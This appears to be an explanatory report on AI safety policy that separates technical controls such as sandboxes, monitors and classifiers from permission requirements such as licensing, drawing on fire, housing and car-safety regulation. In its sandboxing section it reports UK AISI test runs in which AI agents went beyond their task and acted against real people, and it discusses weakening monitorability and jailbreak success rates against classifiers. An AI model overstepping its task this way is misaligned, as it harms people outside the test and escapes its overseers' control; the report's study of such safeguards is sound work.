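# Technical Safeguards and Permission Requirements in AI Safety Policy

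## Technical controls and permission requirements: what each does

Safety policy relies on technical controls, which by themselves make harm less likely or less severe, and permission requirements, which prevent an activity from going ahead until someone approves it. A single AI law can contain both, just as the rules for a house can require both a smoke alarm, which is a control, and a building permit, which is a permission.

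The alarm works by waking people up. Working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to figures from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US body that writes fire codes, reported in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). An earlier NFPA study, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, compared deaths per 1,000 reported fires. The rate was 23% lower in homes with battery-powered alarms than in homes with neither alarms nor sprinklers, 63% lower with hardwired alarms, and 90% lower with both hardwired alarms and sprinklers. Homes with hardwired alarms are probably newer and safer in other ways too, so the devices can't account for the whole difference.

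A building permit lets a builder start work, and the main burden of getting one is delay. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, measured the cost of approval in Los Angeles County, where some owners take a project through the whole approval process and then sell the land with its permits attached. They compared listings of the same parcels with and without approval and found that approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or $48 per square foot. Fees due before the permit is issued come to about 1.2% of the value of the raw land, and architects' and engineers' work to about 12.6%, so buyers are paying mainly for the approval. About 35% of similar projects without permits had a finished building within four years, and land sold with permits was about 10 percentage points more likely to have one, though this evidence is weaker because it compares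 different projects. The study did not measure any fires or collapses that the reviews prevented, so it does not show that permits are a bad bargain.

A regulator can combine the two measures by refusing to license an AI system that lacks required safeguards, much as a permit office can refuse a building plan that has no fire alarms. The safeguards provide the protection, and licensing is one way to get developers to adopt them.

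### The terms

A *technical control* is a device, program or setting that itself makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a smoke alarm, a seat belt or a filter on an AI system's answers. A *standard* specifies what a control must be or achieve, such as how loud an alarm must sound. A *permission requirement* is a rule that an activity may not begin or continue without the consent of a named body. A *permission regime* is the law, agency and procedure used to administer a set of such requirements.

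A standard can exist without any permission requirement. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, sells it without prior consent and is responsible for it afterwards. For example, an alarm manufacturer might test its own product and print a conformity mark on the box. *Recall power* is legal authority to stop or withdraw a product already in use, as when a regulator orders the withdrawal of a faulty batch of alarms. A *disclosure duty* requires someone to publish or report information, such as the number of alarms that failed, but doesn't require anyone's consent.

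These arrangements differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A product that needs permission stays off the market, while one subject only to self-certification, recall power or a disclosure duty goes on sale.

### Permits as a legal form

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an administrative agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The agency's power must come from statute, the agency must have discretion in using it, and a court must be able to review the decision. Anything that meets these conditions is a permit, whatever its name, and US administrative law defines "license" to include certificates, registrations and charters as well as permits. Permits are stricter than exemptions, which require no permission, but less strict than outright prohibitions, which allow no exceptions.

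Biber and Ruhl distinguish specific permits from general ones. An activity that requires a specific permit is prohibited until the agency approves it. The applicant files evidence, officials assess it and negotiate terms, the public may comment, and the agency issues an order that opponents can challenge in court. For a general permit, the agency does its analysis once and authorizes a whole class of activity, which anyone who fits the class may carry out until the agency prohibits it. Their Regulatory Review article, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, illustrates the two types with the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which needed its own long approval, and the US Army Corps of Engineers' blanket permits, which let people fill wetlands in certain circumstances without filing any paperwork. Intermediate forms include notice-of-intent systems, under which a firm tells the agency what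 it plans and proceeds unless the agency steps in.

The right form of permit depends on how much harm the activity could cause and how much that harm varies from one instance to the next. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits where both are low, specific permits where both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. They reason that individual review is worthwhile only if it tailors the decision to the applicant, and it adds nothing when every instance carries much the same risk.

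Specific permits let the agency know who is doing what and where, which helps with enforcement, and they give the public a chance to object. They also have fixed costs, which burden small firms most, while incumbents that have already been through the process find renewal easier. Biber and Ruhl think even the burden has some use, since heavy paperwork may deter people whose harmful activity brings little benefit. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, disagreed, arguing that a tax proportional to the harm would deter the same people and that the money would go to someone, whereas time spent on forms is lost.

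The older and more basic objection to permits concerns discretion. In 1995 the law professor Richard Epstein called them "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system" and, in practice, a "racket", as quoted in the original version of *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014). Johnston, a legal scholar who takes up Epstein's argument, contrasts permits with the common law, under which owners use their land as they like and pay damages if they injure others, though a court may stop them after weighing the harm against the value of the activity. According to the abstract of *Environmental Permits*, a neighbour who wants the activity stopped has to prove the case and bear the cost of proving it. A permit regime moves that burden to the owner. Johnston argues that under US wetlands law, owners bargain because building without a permit risks fines and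 even prison, and they typically get their permit by paying a private firm to preserve land somewhere else.

Defenders justify permits by arguing that some harm is irreversible or too great for damages to compensate. Johnston's best point is that officials in a regime justified this way end up selling their consent. Biber and Ruhl concede that the permit power is vast and open to abuse, but they call most of Epstein's account a caricature. They offer general permits as a partial remedy because uniform terms leave an official little to bargain over.

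That seems right, though incomplete. Los Angeles uses both kinds of review in one process. Planning decisions are discretionary, and political appointees hear appeals in public. At the later technical stage, a plan that meets the rules gets its permit. Epstein's objection applies most strongly to the planning stage and much less to the technical one. It doesn't apply to smoke alarms, or to a standard for which builders certify their own compliance.

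### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

Epstein's common-law alternative is to let people act and make them pay for the damage. How well that works depends on the risk, and Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that settle it:

- whether the private party or the public authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay for the harm in full;
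- whether the victims would actually sue;
- what each system costs to administer.

If someone fells a tree in their own garden and it lands on the neighbour's garage, the first three factors favour liability. The owner knows the tree better than any official does, can probably pay for the damage, and cannot hide having caused it. By contrast, the losses from a nuclear accident or a widely used drug with harmful side effects may exceed everything the firm owns, and when a disease develops slowly, it may be impossible to show who caused it.

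In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell turned most of this into a small model. A party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h, which differs from party to party. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only liability, with assets y and a chance q of being sued, instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), so it takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or h is above y.

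Regulators in the model cannot see each party's h, so they set one standard for everyone, at the level of care that would be right for a party of average risk. That standard is too strict for safer parties and too lax for riskier ones. Combining regulation with liability partly corrects the faults of each, because everyone meets a minimum standard and the threat of liability pushes riskier parties beyond it. The minimum can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone.

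In Shavell's numerical example, parties' accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with all amounts equally likely. The best single standard is $86.12 of care. If parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone does better than that standard, and liability combined with a $70 minimum does better still. If they have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to add anything, and the $86.12 standard alone is best. If victims always sue and injurers can always pay, liability alone is enough. Between those extremes, using both works best, which is why Shavell calls joint use generally advantageous.

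In Shavell's model, "regulation" means a standard that parties must meet in order to act. The model leaves out queues, the cost of delay, and the chance that a reviewer wrongly rejects an applicant. Shavell acknowledges that it also omits administrative costs, which he thinks favour liability because courts have to act only after harm has happened. The result therefore supports combining minimum standards with liability. It does not settle whether parties should also need approval beforehand, since a self-certified standard would fit the model about as well as a licensed one.

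### Four questions for any case

To compare safety rules across industries, four questions are enough:

1. What reduces the harm?
2. Whose consent does the activity need, and when?
3. What does that consent depend on?
4. What did the control and the permission each cost, and what did each prevent?

For the Los Angeles house, alarms and sound construction reduce the harm. The city must also approve the project before building starts, which depends on officials' judgement at the planning stage and then on compliance with technical rules. Permission raises the price of vacant land by about half, but none of the studies above measured the harm it prevents. Such gaps are common because a refused project leaves no record of the harm it would have done. Medicines are a partial exception because approval depends on trials that the applicant must carry out.

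### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the answers have to stay separate. Suppose developers release 100 AI models a year, and two of them would each do $1bn of harm. A technical control costs $2m per release and cuts the harm from a bad release by 80%. The government can also require a review before each release. Each review costs $1m to carry out and another $5m in delay, so reviewing all 100 models costs $600m a year. The reviewers stop half of the bad releases.

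| Situation without the review | What the review changes | Harm prevented | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developer has the control | Reviewers stop one bad release | $1bn | $600m | gain of $400m |
| Every developer has the control | Reviewers stop one bad release, which would now do only $200m of harm | $200m | $600m | loss of $400m |
| Half have the control, with one bad release in each half | The other 50 releases adopt the control, and reviewers stop nothing | $800m | $600m, plus $100m for the added controls | gain of $100m |

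The first two rows involve the same review. One shows a $400m gain and the other a $400m loss only because they differ in what developers would have done without it. The $100m gain in the third row depends on the assumption that the remaining developers would never have adopted the control without a review. If a self-certified standard backed by recall power had persuaded them, society would have gained $700m without spending $600m on reviews.

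The reviewers' skill matters as well. In the first row of the table, they must stop at least 30% of the bad releases for the review to cover its cost. Deciding by coin toss would stop half of them on average, but it would also stop 49 harmless releases. If a harmless release is worth $20m to its users, deciding this way would lose $980m of value to gain $400m. The table leaves out harmless releases stopped by mistake, so it overstates the value of any reviewer who cannot tell a dangerous release from a safe one.

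If every developer already has the control, even a perfect review would prevent only $400m of harm at a cost of $600m. Review could still be worthwhile if each bad release did more than $3bn of harm instead of $1bn. Even the original review, which catches only half of the bad releases that get past the control, would then prevent more harm than it costs, because a fifth of all bad releases get past the control.

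## Which AI safety measures are controls and which are permissions

AI policy documents list dozens of measures, including filters, tests, licences and reports, under terms such as "safeguard" or "mitigation". Some of these measures reduce harm directly, while others require someone to wait for consent. Several common ones do neither, and at least one does both.

| Measure | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
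| Sandboxing | Technical control | Limits what an AI system can reach, whatever it attempts |
| Monitoring | Technical control | Catches harmful actions in time to stop them, if something acts on the alert |
| Classifiers | Technical control | Block harmful requests and answers |
| Protection of model weights | Technical control | Makes a trained model harder to steal |
| Rate limits | Technical control | Cap how much one user can do in a given time |
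| Licence to train | Permission requirement | Training may not start until a regulator consents |
| Pre-release approval | Permission requirement | A finished model stays private until a regulator consents |
| Export licence | Permission requirement | A model or chip may not go abroad until the government consents |
| Mandatory third-party certification | Permission requirement | A product may not go on sale until an outside body certifies it |
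| Evaluations | Neither | Measure what a model can do and leave the model as it was |
| Audits | Neither | Check whether a developer's practices match its rules |
| Incident reports | Neither | Inform others about something that has already happened |
| Liability | Neither | Makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards |
| Trusted access | Both | Keeps a less restricted model from the public and makes each user apply for it |

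Certification is on the permission list only because it is mandatory. A developer can sell its model without a voluntary certificate, but once a law bars the sale of uncertified models, the developer needs the certifier's permission, even if the certifier is a private company.

The measures marked "neither" can matter a great deal, but only by leading someone to act. Liability gives a firm a reason to pay for controls, as in Shavell's model, and an incident report may prompt a recall. If evaluators find that a model can help design a weapon, the model stays just as dangerous until its developer adds a filter or withholds it.

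### How the main controls work

Sandboxing means running an AI system inside a closed computing environment. The developer gives the system only the files and tools its task needs, blocks or restricts its internet access, and may limit how long it can work alone. If the system makes a mistake or attempts something harmful, the damage should stay inside that environment. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends such limits partly because they still restrict the harm when other safeguards fail.

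A tight sandbox also makes some work harder. In a hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs the agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most testing after it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them.

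Monitoring starts by recording the commands an AI system gives to other software, the results, and often the reasoning it writes out. A second program, now commonly another language model, checks that record for mistakes and unauthorised actions. When it finds one, it can block the action or pass the case to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats this last step as the source of the protection, since an alert prevents nothing unless it leads to a response. Monitoring uses computing power and reviewers' time, and detailed records of what users do raise privacy problems. It is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening.

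A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. To build one, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first writes rules in plain language, such as that the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. An AI model then generates many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. Such a classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also wrongly blocks more harmless ones, which are called *false positives*.

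The remaining two controls, weight security and rate limits, are simpler. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement. Developers protect the weights with ordinary security measures such as locked buildings, strict logins and background checks on staff. Rate limits slow down anyone who needs many answers to do harm.

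### What classifiers cost

Classifiers have better published figures on their drawbacks than most AI safety measures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version needed 23.7% more computing. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safety rules from 86% to 4.4%.

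The second version is much cheaper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use. For a service that spends $1m on running a model, the classifier bill would fall from $237,000 to about $10,000. Wrongful refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500 per million harmless requests.

Most of the compute saving comes from checking in two stages. A *probe*, a very simple classifier that reuses calculations the main model has already made, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier that sees both the request and the answer. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm triggers a second check, not a refusal. For example, if the second check adds 50% to the compute needed for an answer, but only one exchange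 in 50 reaches it, average compute rises by 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold saving compared with Anthropic's own single-stage classifier.

Anthropic asked people to attack the second version, and they made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness. These tests measure how often attacks succeed, but they can't show how many of the blocked attempts would have caused real harm, so the benefits are still largely unmeasured.

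The two kinds of measure also differ in how much harm a mistake does. A classifier's false positive blocks one answer to one user, who notices at once and can complain. If a regulator wrongly refuses to approve a model, every potential user loses the whole product, and most of them never learn what they missed. A false positive rate of 0.05% is therefore tolerable for a filter, but we can't infer from this what rate would be tolerable for a licensing office.

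### Trusted access and other mixed cases

Filters work less well when the harm depends on who is asking. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same question about a software flaw, and a classifier given only the question must allow both or block both. One solution is trusted access, in which the developer gives a more capable or less restricted model only to vetted users.

OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A later version had three levels. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards, approved defenders got safeguards that interfered less with their work, and a smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised jobs such as authorised attacks that test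 an organisation's defences.

For the public, this is a technical control, because most people never reach the less restricted model and so fewer can misuse it. It is also a permission requirement for each user. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the work they want to do, and OpenAI warns them that "Approval is not automatic" and that buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The protection depends on how well OpenAI vets applicants. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other safeguards.

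OpenAI's approval is not a permit in Biber and Ruhl's sense, because no statute prohibits the activity and no agency makes the decision. A refused applicant can also try another developer. For a small security firm, though, the experience is similar, because it has to submit a form and wait for a decision that involves a good deal of discretion. One of OpenAI's criteria, for example, is whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The company seems aware of the problem, since it wrote in April that it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it wanted objective criteria and automated checks. An automatic identity check comes close to a general permit, since anyone who meets the terms can go ahead, but the top level still works like a specific permit.

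In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved, as the Associated Press reported in O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The restriction still worked as a control because it kept the model from most people, but customers now needed the administration's consent. By August, OpenAI had a new GPT-5.6-Cyber model, again for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

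An evaluation's category depends on how its result is used. If a developer tests whether a model can write malicious software, publishes the score, and releases the model on the planned date whatever the result, the test only provides information. If the law forbids release until a regulator accepts the result, the test is part of a permission requirement, as drug trials are for medicines. A control can also become a condition of consent, as when a new classifier ended the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

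Promises that developers make to themselves, such as holding a model back if a test score crosses a line, fall between these cases. The developer decides for itself whether to release the model, and it can rewrite the promise. Such a promise creates a permission requirement only if a law makes it binding. AISI's pause was similar because the institute stopped its own tests and decided for itself when the new controls were good enough to restart.

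Some controls include a request for consent. For example, a developer can set up an AI agent so that it cannot run code or open a database until a person clicks "approve". This is still a technical control because it restricts the program. The person in charge of the program can approve the action without asking anyone else.

### How published lists sort the measures

Most published lists of safety measures don't separate controls from permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, separates technical measures from administrative ones, but its "access control" category includes both sandboxing, which restricts a program, and user verification, which makes a person wait for approval.

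The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, published in July 2025, gives a much broader list. It lists 831 measures taken from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a California bill. The researchers tried sorting the measures by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk in question, and by whether the measure targets the technology or human behaviour. They settled on a mixture of the life-cycle and technical-versus-human schemes, which accommodated the most measures. The counts below come from the follow-up paper of the same name by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025).

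| Category | Measures | Share | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | |

The 12% figure partly reflects how finely the source documents divide up their advice, since two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures. The technical category also leaves out some technical controls. The operational category contains monitoring after release (50 measures), access management (23), staged deployment (8) and incident response (30), which includes emergency shutdown. Counting all of these as technical would raise the technical total to 212, about a quarter of the list.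 Even on that generous count, most of what the 13 documents recommend is testing, paperwork, management and disclosure, which reduce harm only if they lead someone to act. Saeri and colleagues do not claim that frequent measures are more important, and they did not assess what any measure costs or how well it works.

Sorting safety measures by whether they act on technology or people does not separate controls from permissions. A whistleblower hotline, a staff background check and a government licence all act on people, but only the licence is a permission requirement. The MIT scheme divides parts of the consent process among several categories. It puts a company board's power to veto a release under governance, identity checks on users under operations, and notifying the government before release under transparency. It has no category for government consent, because the project set out to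 collect measures that organisations could take themselves. Someone using the list to choose measures for legislation would therefore need to add licensing and pre-release approval.

### The worry that technical tools deflect law

Distinguishing controls from permissions guards against mistaking an approval process for protection. The opposite worry is that firms offer technical tools to avoid binding law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this worry from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can design code to reduce the burden the law places on them.

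Yew and Judge describe two ways of doing this. The first is to avoid existing law. A firm that encrypts personal data before sharing it, or trains a model on computer-generated data, may argue that privacy law no longer applies. The second is to influence future laws. Yew and Judge include open-source releases, evaluations, and alignment techniques (training methods that steer a model towards its developer's intentions) in this second group.

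Yew and Judge's best example is evaluations. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but describe the science of testing as immature when legislators propose binding rules. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a cycle in which companies fund more research on testing, the research makes voluntary commitments look more scientific, and binding law still seems premature.

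The evidence for all this is company statements, submissions to governments and legal analysis. It shows that firms make the argument, but not that the argument has weakened a law. The closest thing to a measured effect is in the EU, where Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to leave out open-source software. The final Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, but legislators may have had their own reasons for the exemption.

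The claim that these techniques are immature may also be true. AISI, which has no models to sell, calls many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood. But a test too unreliable for a statute is also a shaky basis for a developer's voluntary threshold. Developers' best reply is that they can correct a bad threshold in a week, which a legislature can't do. That is a good reason for a statute to let a regulator set and revise the thresholds, but a weak reason to have no statute.

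The worry also applies more to some measures than to others. Evaluations and open-source releases do not themselves reduce harm, so a firm that offers them in place of law gives the public little. But a classifier that blocks 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed reduces harm regardless of why the firm installed it. This is consistent with Yew and Judge's argument, since they do not claim that the tools are ineffective.

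In June 2026, OpenAI accepted some permission requirements but disagreed with the administration over who should give consent and for how long. It promised "stronger safeguards and a phased release" for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the same announcement said that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default". But it restricted the release as the administration had asked, and it was already running its own approval scheme.

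A better test of motive is whether a firm would accept a law requiring the control it offers. A developer can oppose licensing but still support a binding standard with self-certification and recall power. If it opposes the standard too, Yew and Judge's explanation becomes more likely. Amodei's phrase slightly supports their explanation because in it he objects to prescriptive law in general, not just to prior approval, but one line from a letter is weak evidence of what a company would accept.

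## Cars: the same safety equipment under self-certification and under prior approval

The United States and the European Union require much the same safety equipment in new cars, but only the EU makes manufacturers get approval before they sell a model. In the US, manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to the agency's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. If a car fails to meet a standard or has a dangerous defect, its manufacturer has to recall it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

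In the EU, a new car model needs *type approval*. The manufacturer submits examples to a national approval authority, a testing body checks them against the standards, and the authority issues a certificate that is valid throughout the EU. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved examples. Aircraft regulators certify designs in a similar way, and the EU's AI Act requires a related procedure, conformity assessment, for high-risk AI systems.

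The US approach depends on someone finding faults after the sale. In 2015 and 2018, the US transportation department's inspector general found problems in the NHTSA office that investigates defects. Under type approval, examiners look for some faults before the sale, but they see only a few cars of each model, so the EU also needs recalls.

### One device under both systems

Electronic stability control (ESC) automatically brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or to slide straight ahead in a bend. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made ESC compulsory, and the rule took full effect for most new vehicles in September 2011. The agency estimated from crash data that ESC cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. It also estimated that ESC would save between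 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

NHTSA credited its rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives. About 29% of 2006 models already had ESC, and manufacturers planned to reach 71% by 2011 without the rule, so the agency counted only the increase from 71% to 100%. That increase would cost $985m a year, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office. NHTSA estimated the cost per "equivalent life" saved, a unit that counts injuries as fractions of a death, at $180,000 to $330,000 with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, and $260,000 to $450,000 at 7%.

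These forecasts have been fairly accurate. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated that ESC saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it. Scaled up to a full fleet, that is roughly 6,500 lives a year, which is within the 2007 range, though the scaling is crude because people tend to drive newer cars more.

The rule also shows that a regulator can set a standard before it has a test for everything the standard requires. NHTSA had a test for spinning but no repeatable test for sliding straight on in a turn. It considered delaying the rule or dropping the requirement to limit such sliding, and rejected both options on safety grounds. Instead it included the ability to limit such sliding in its definition of an ESC system, specified the necessary components, and promised more research. A similar choice arises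 when AI developers call their tests too immature for binding rules, although NHTSA had an easier job because ESC systems on sale already had the parts it wanted.

In Europe, electronic stability control (ESC) requires type approval, under conditions set out in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 140* (2018), the Spanish text of a UN regulation that the EU applies. The technical requirements are close enough to other countries' that the Australian Government (2017) accepts those of both the UN regulation and a US-sponsored global technical regulation on ESC as equivalent to its own.

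### How many lives the equipment saves

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the US from 1960 to 2012. The estimate starts with the percentage by which each device cuts the risk of death. NHTSA worked out these percentages mainly by comparing cars built just before and just after a model got the device. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who would die in head-on crashes with other vehicles if they were in 1960 cars without seat belts.

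| Equipment | Cut in risk | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 car, no belt worn | | 1,000 | |
| Steering column that absorbs the impact | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The actual calculation works backwards from recorded deaths. If police record 381 deaths in cars with all of this equipment, Kahane infers that the equipment saved 619 other people. Nobody can identify those people, and to that extent he calls the inference "a leap of faith." He also assumes that people would have driven just as much and in the same way without the equipment. He notes that if many more people had died, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter driver licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

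Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives, more than half. The fastest growth, from 4,835 lives a year in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, came when states began requiring people to wear belts. Most cars had had belts for years, so neither self-certification nor prior approval would have made much difference to that gain.

The standards' contribution is less clear. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety equipment prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 64% of them, 552,174, to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. NHTSA's announcement credits the standards with the full total.

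Even the 64% depends on a debatable assumption. Simons and colleagues assume that, without a standard, the share of cars with a device would have stayed where it was when NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30% of cars had the device then, they credit the standard with the other 70% permanently. ESC is a counterexample, since manufacturers were planning to raise its share from 29% to 71% without being required to. However, Congress had told NHTSA in 2005 to write a rollover standard, so some of those plans may have anticipated the rule. The study could also understate a standard's effect where early voluntary versions of a device worked less well than the standard later required.

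Publicity can also get equipment into cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, estimates that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The institute has no power to stop a sale or order a recall. It assumed that the share of cars with good ratings would not have risen without the tests, so its estimate is probably too high. The estimate also overlaps with NHTSA's count.

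### What the equipment costs

NHTSA's contractors work out the cost of safety equipment by taking cars apart and pricing the components. Using this method, *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) found that equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 to the average 2019 passenger car, about 9.2% of its cost. This figure includes equipment manufacturers added voluntarily before a standard required it.

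*Cost Per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2004) gives the best-known estimate of cost per life. It divides the $11.35bn that a core group of devices added to the price of new 2002 vehicles by the 20,851 lives those devices saved in 2002, which gives $544,000 per life. For 1968 to 2002 as a whole, the figure is $751,000. At the time, the transportation department considered anything up to $3m per life acceptable.

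Kahane presented these as order-of-magnitude figures. They leave out the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, which understates the equipment's cost, and the injuries it prevents, which understates its benefit. The costs and benefits also fall at different times, because buyers in 2002 paid for equipment that would save lives for years, while most of the lives saved in 2002 were in older cars.

The 2024 study by Simons and colleagues fills some of these gaps. It puts the total cost from 1968 to 2019, including fuel, at $1.05tn in 2019 dollars. That is about $1.2m for each of the 860,000 lives saved, still without counting injuries prevented. The economic losses avoided, such as medical bills and lost work, come to $3.7tn, which alone exceeds the cost. Adding a value for lost life and health raises the benefits to $17.3tn.

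The Cafe Hayek blog post *Thank you NHTSA* (2005) objects to the $544,000 figure because the death rate per mile had already fallen steeply between 1920 and 1960, before federal regulation. It argues that richer people buy safer cars, so ignoring the trend gives regulators too much credit. This is less of a problem for Kahane's method than it may seem, because he compares nearly identical cars with and without a device instead of inferring the effect from the national trend. The objection does weaken the claim that the law saved all those lives. It affects the $544,000 figure much less, because a belt that a manufacturer would have fitted anyway adds both its cost and the lives it saves to the calculation. The post concedes that the official cost includes some improvements that would have happened voluntarily.

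All of these figures are costs of the technical controls. They don't measure what an EU manufacturer spends to get type approval, or what a US manufacturer saves by not needing it.

### Comparing EU and US cars directly

Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) compared the safety of EU and US cars directly in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*. They worked at the University of Michigan and at SAFER, a vehicle safety centre at Chalmers University in Sweden, with French and British partners. The EU and the US were then negotiating a trade agreement, and manufacturers wanted to avoid the expense of testing and adapting the same model for both markets. The car industry commissioned the study, according to *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for stricter road safety rules.

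The researchers tested whether cars built to EU standards would be as safe as US cars on American roads, and whether US cars would be as safe as EU cars on European roads. Flannagan and colleagues explain that injury rates can't be compared directly because each side's crash records cover only its own cars, so the rates reflect where and how people drive as well as how safe the cars are. The researchers therefore used statistical models to estimate the risk of injury for each group of cars, and applied both models to the same set of crashes. They used three statistical approaches to see whether the results agreed.

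Flannagan and colleagues report in their summary that EU cars had a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, and that their driver-side mirrors did more to prevent lane-change crashes. US cars did better in rollovers and had an advantage in headlamps. ETSC, which opposes accepting US cars as equivalent, cites the study as showing that EU models were 33% safer in frontal and side crashes, but doesn't mention rollovers in the same passage.

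The rollover result is uncertain. In the 2018 journal version, Flannagan and colleagues applied both models to a typical European set of rollovers. The US model predicted a 6.7% risk of serious or fatal injury and the EU model 10.3%, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.0 percentage points. The gap is smaller than the combined uncertainty, and the researchers say only that US cars "most likely" have the lower risk.

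The study can't isolate the effect of prior approval because the two groups of cars also meet different standards and differ in size, in their buyers and in the crash ratings their manufacturers compete on. If approval itself made cars much safer, we might expect EU cars to do better in every kind of crash. The mixed results fit better with the idea that each side's cars do well at whatever its standards and ratings emphasise, though that is a guess from one uncertain comparison. A cleaner test would compare how often a single device, such as ESC, fails in cars sold under each system when it is built to the same technical standard.

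### The price of saving a year of life

A wider comparison, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), has the same gap. Tengs and colleagues collected published US cost estimates for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death, adjusted them to be comparable, and divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10bn per year of life saved.

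| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

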